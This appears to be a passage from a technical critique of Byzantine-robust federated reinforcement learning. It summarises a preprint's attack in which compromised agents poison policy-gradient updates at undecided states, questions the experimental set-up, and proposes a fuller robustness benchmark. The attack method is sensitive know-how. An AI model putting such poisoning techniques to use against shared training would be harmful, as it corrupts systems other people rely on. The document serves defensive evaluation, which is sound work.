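*When to Intervene?*, a preprint from October 2026, reports an attack that beats this ensemble. It claims that when an attacker tampers matters separately from which false update it sends. The compromised agents use only local information, without access to the other agents' gradients or the aggregation rule. They tamper at states where the policy is most undecided between actions, and try to steer it towards a fixed action there. They also keep each message no longer than their honest gradient and within a range based on their own past updates.

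The largest effects were on LunarLander. In an ensemble of five FedPG-BR groups, average returns in three runs fell from about 229, 212 and 245 to 81, 74 and −125, although the attackers tampered at only about 5.7 per cent of states. In a single federation that used the median, the average return fell by 434 points.

To test timing by itself, the preprint builds the false update the same way each time and changes only the states at which the attack tampers. On LunarLander with the FedPG-BR ensemble, tampering at undecided states lowered the return by 219 points on average, compared with 116 for random states. Tampering at every state lowered it by only 27.

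Three runs are too few to establish the size of this difference. In one of them, random choice did more damage than targeted choice, 198 points against 148. A separate random-choice test under the same conditions gave 92 points, so the two random-choice results differ by more than the average gap between the methods. Random choice also tampered at slightly more states, 7.2 per cent on average, so the budgets did not match exactly.

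The comparison between defences is also hard to interpret. In the single federation on LunarLander, simple averaging scored 57 points higher under attack than without it, while the robust rules lost between 193 and 434. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing upright, simple averaging lost 351 points and FedPG-BR only 71. On CartPole, the FedPG-BR ensemble lost 111 points on average, but one of the three runs was unharmed. The attack's effect evidently depends on both the task and the rule, but these experiments do not establish how.

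Several choices in the set-up favour the attacker or make its success harder to explain:

- The experiment places exactly two attackers in each of the five groups. No group is free of them, so the voting guarantee does not apply. A random draw would produce this even split only about once in 40 times.
- The trimmed mean discards one value from each end in groups with two attackers, and five from each end in a federation with ten. A server that knew the number of attackers would discard more.
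- The settings for FedPG-BR include two "threshold scales", 1.0 and 0.02, that the original method does not have. Fang and colleagues use the same two numbers to tune their attack on LunarLander. This makes it uncertain whether the preprint tests the original filter.

The even split also leaves two-thirds of every group honest, and a well-chosen robust rule should be able to use that majority. If the results hold up, they suggest a weakness inside the groups more than in the vote.

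The preprint reports no tests of sign-flipping, random-noise or Normalized attacks in the same set-up. Its appendix explains why an ensemble should resist the Normalized attack and why the new attack should get through, but without a direct comparison it is unclear which is stronger against a given defence. The method also has trouble with continuous actions. In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, one form of the attack raised the return in two of three runs, and an adjusted form lowered it in two and raised it in one.

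One countermeasure, which adds up each agent's suspicious behaviour across rounds as the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does in supervised learning, helped somewhat. It cut the median damage in the LunarLander tests to 38 points but rejected between 23 and 32 per cent of honest updates. Fan and colleagues assume that the server cannot track which agent sent each message, and such a server could not use this defence.

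### A more informative test

A single attack strength gives one point on a curve. A better test would vary the flip factor across the reversal threshold. Noise has no such threshold, but a tester can use the size at which ten agents who average random vectors and honest gradients become no more useful than one honest agent alone. Both values depend heavily on the number of attackers:

| Byzantine agents among ten | Flip factor at which the mean reverses | Noise length at which ten agents are worth one |
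|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.5 times an honest error |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.3 times |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 times |

For each Byzantine share, the test could use one value well below the threshold, one just above it and one far above it. The small values test whether a filter misses an attack that resembles honest disagreement, and the large ones test whether a rule limits the effect of an extreme vector. At least one Byzantine share should exceed what the server expects, since an operator would have to guess the share. The report should state the noise distribution, its mean and the total length of the noise vector compared with an honest agent's error.

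The tester should also run every attack against an undefended mean, because a defence may otherwise get credit for surviving an attack that would have done no harm. For methods that filter, the tester should record which vectors the server kept in each round and the length of the true gradient, to show whether flipped gradients pass the filter once the true gradient becomes short, as the arithmetic for FedPG-BR predicts. On tasks with a maximum score, the number of trajectories needed to reach a set return is a better measure than the final return.

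The set should include one adaptive attack, tuned separately to each defence. The Normalized attack is a reasonable choice because it has broken a method that passed the standard tests. Running it once with full knowledge and once with only the attackers' own gradients would show both what the attack can do in principle and what a more realistic attacker could achieve.

Such a test is practical on a small task. Testing three flip factors and three noise sizes at each of four Byzantine shares takes 24 settings, and adding an adaptive attack at each share brings the total to 28. With ten training runs per setting, that is 280 runs. Fan and colleagues report that each CartPole run of FedPG-BR with three attackers among ten agents took 2.5 hours on a 14-core machine without a graphics processor. At that speed, 280 runs done one at a time would take about a month. On LunarLander, where each run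 took 12 hours, they would take nearly five months. A tester might therefore run the full set on CartPole and repeat only the most revealing settings on harder tasks.
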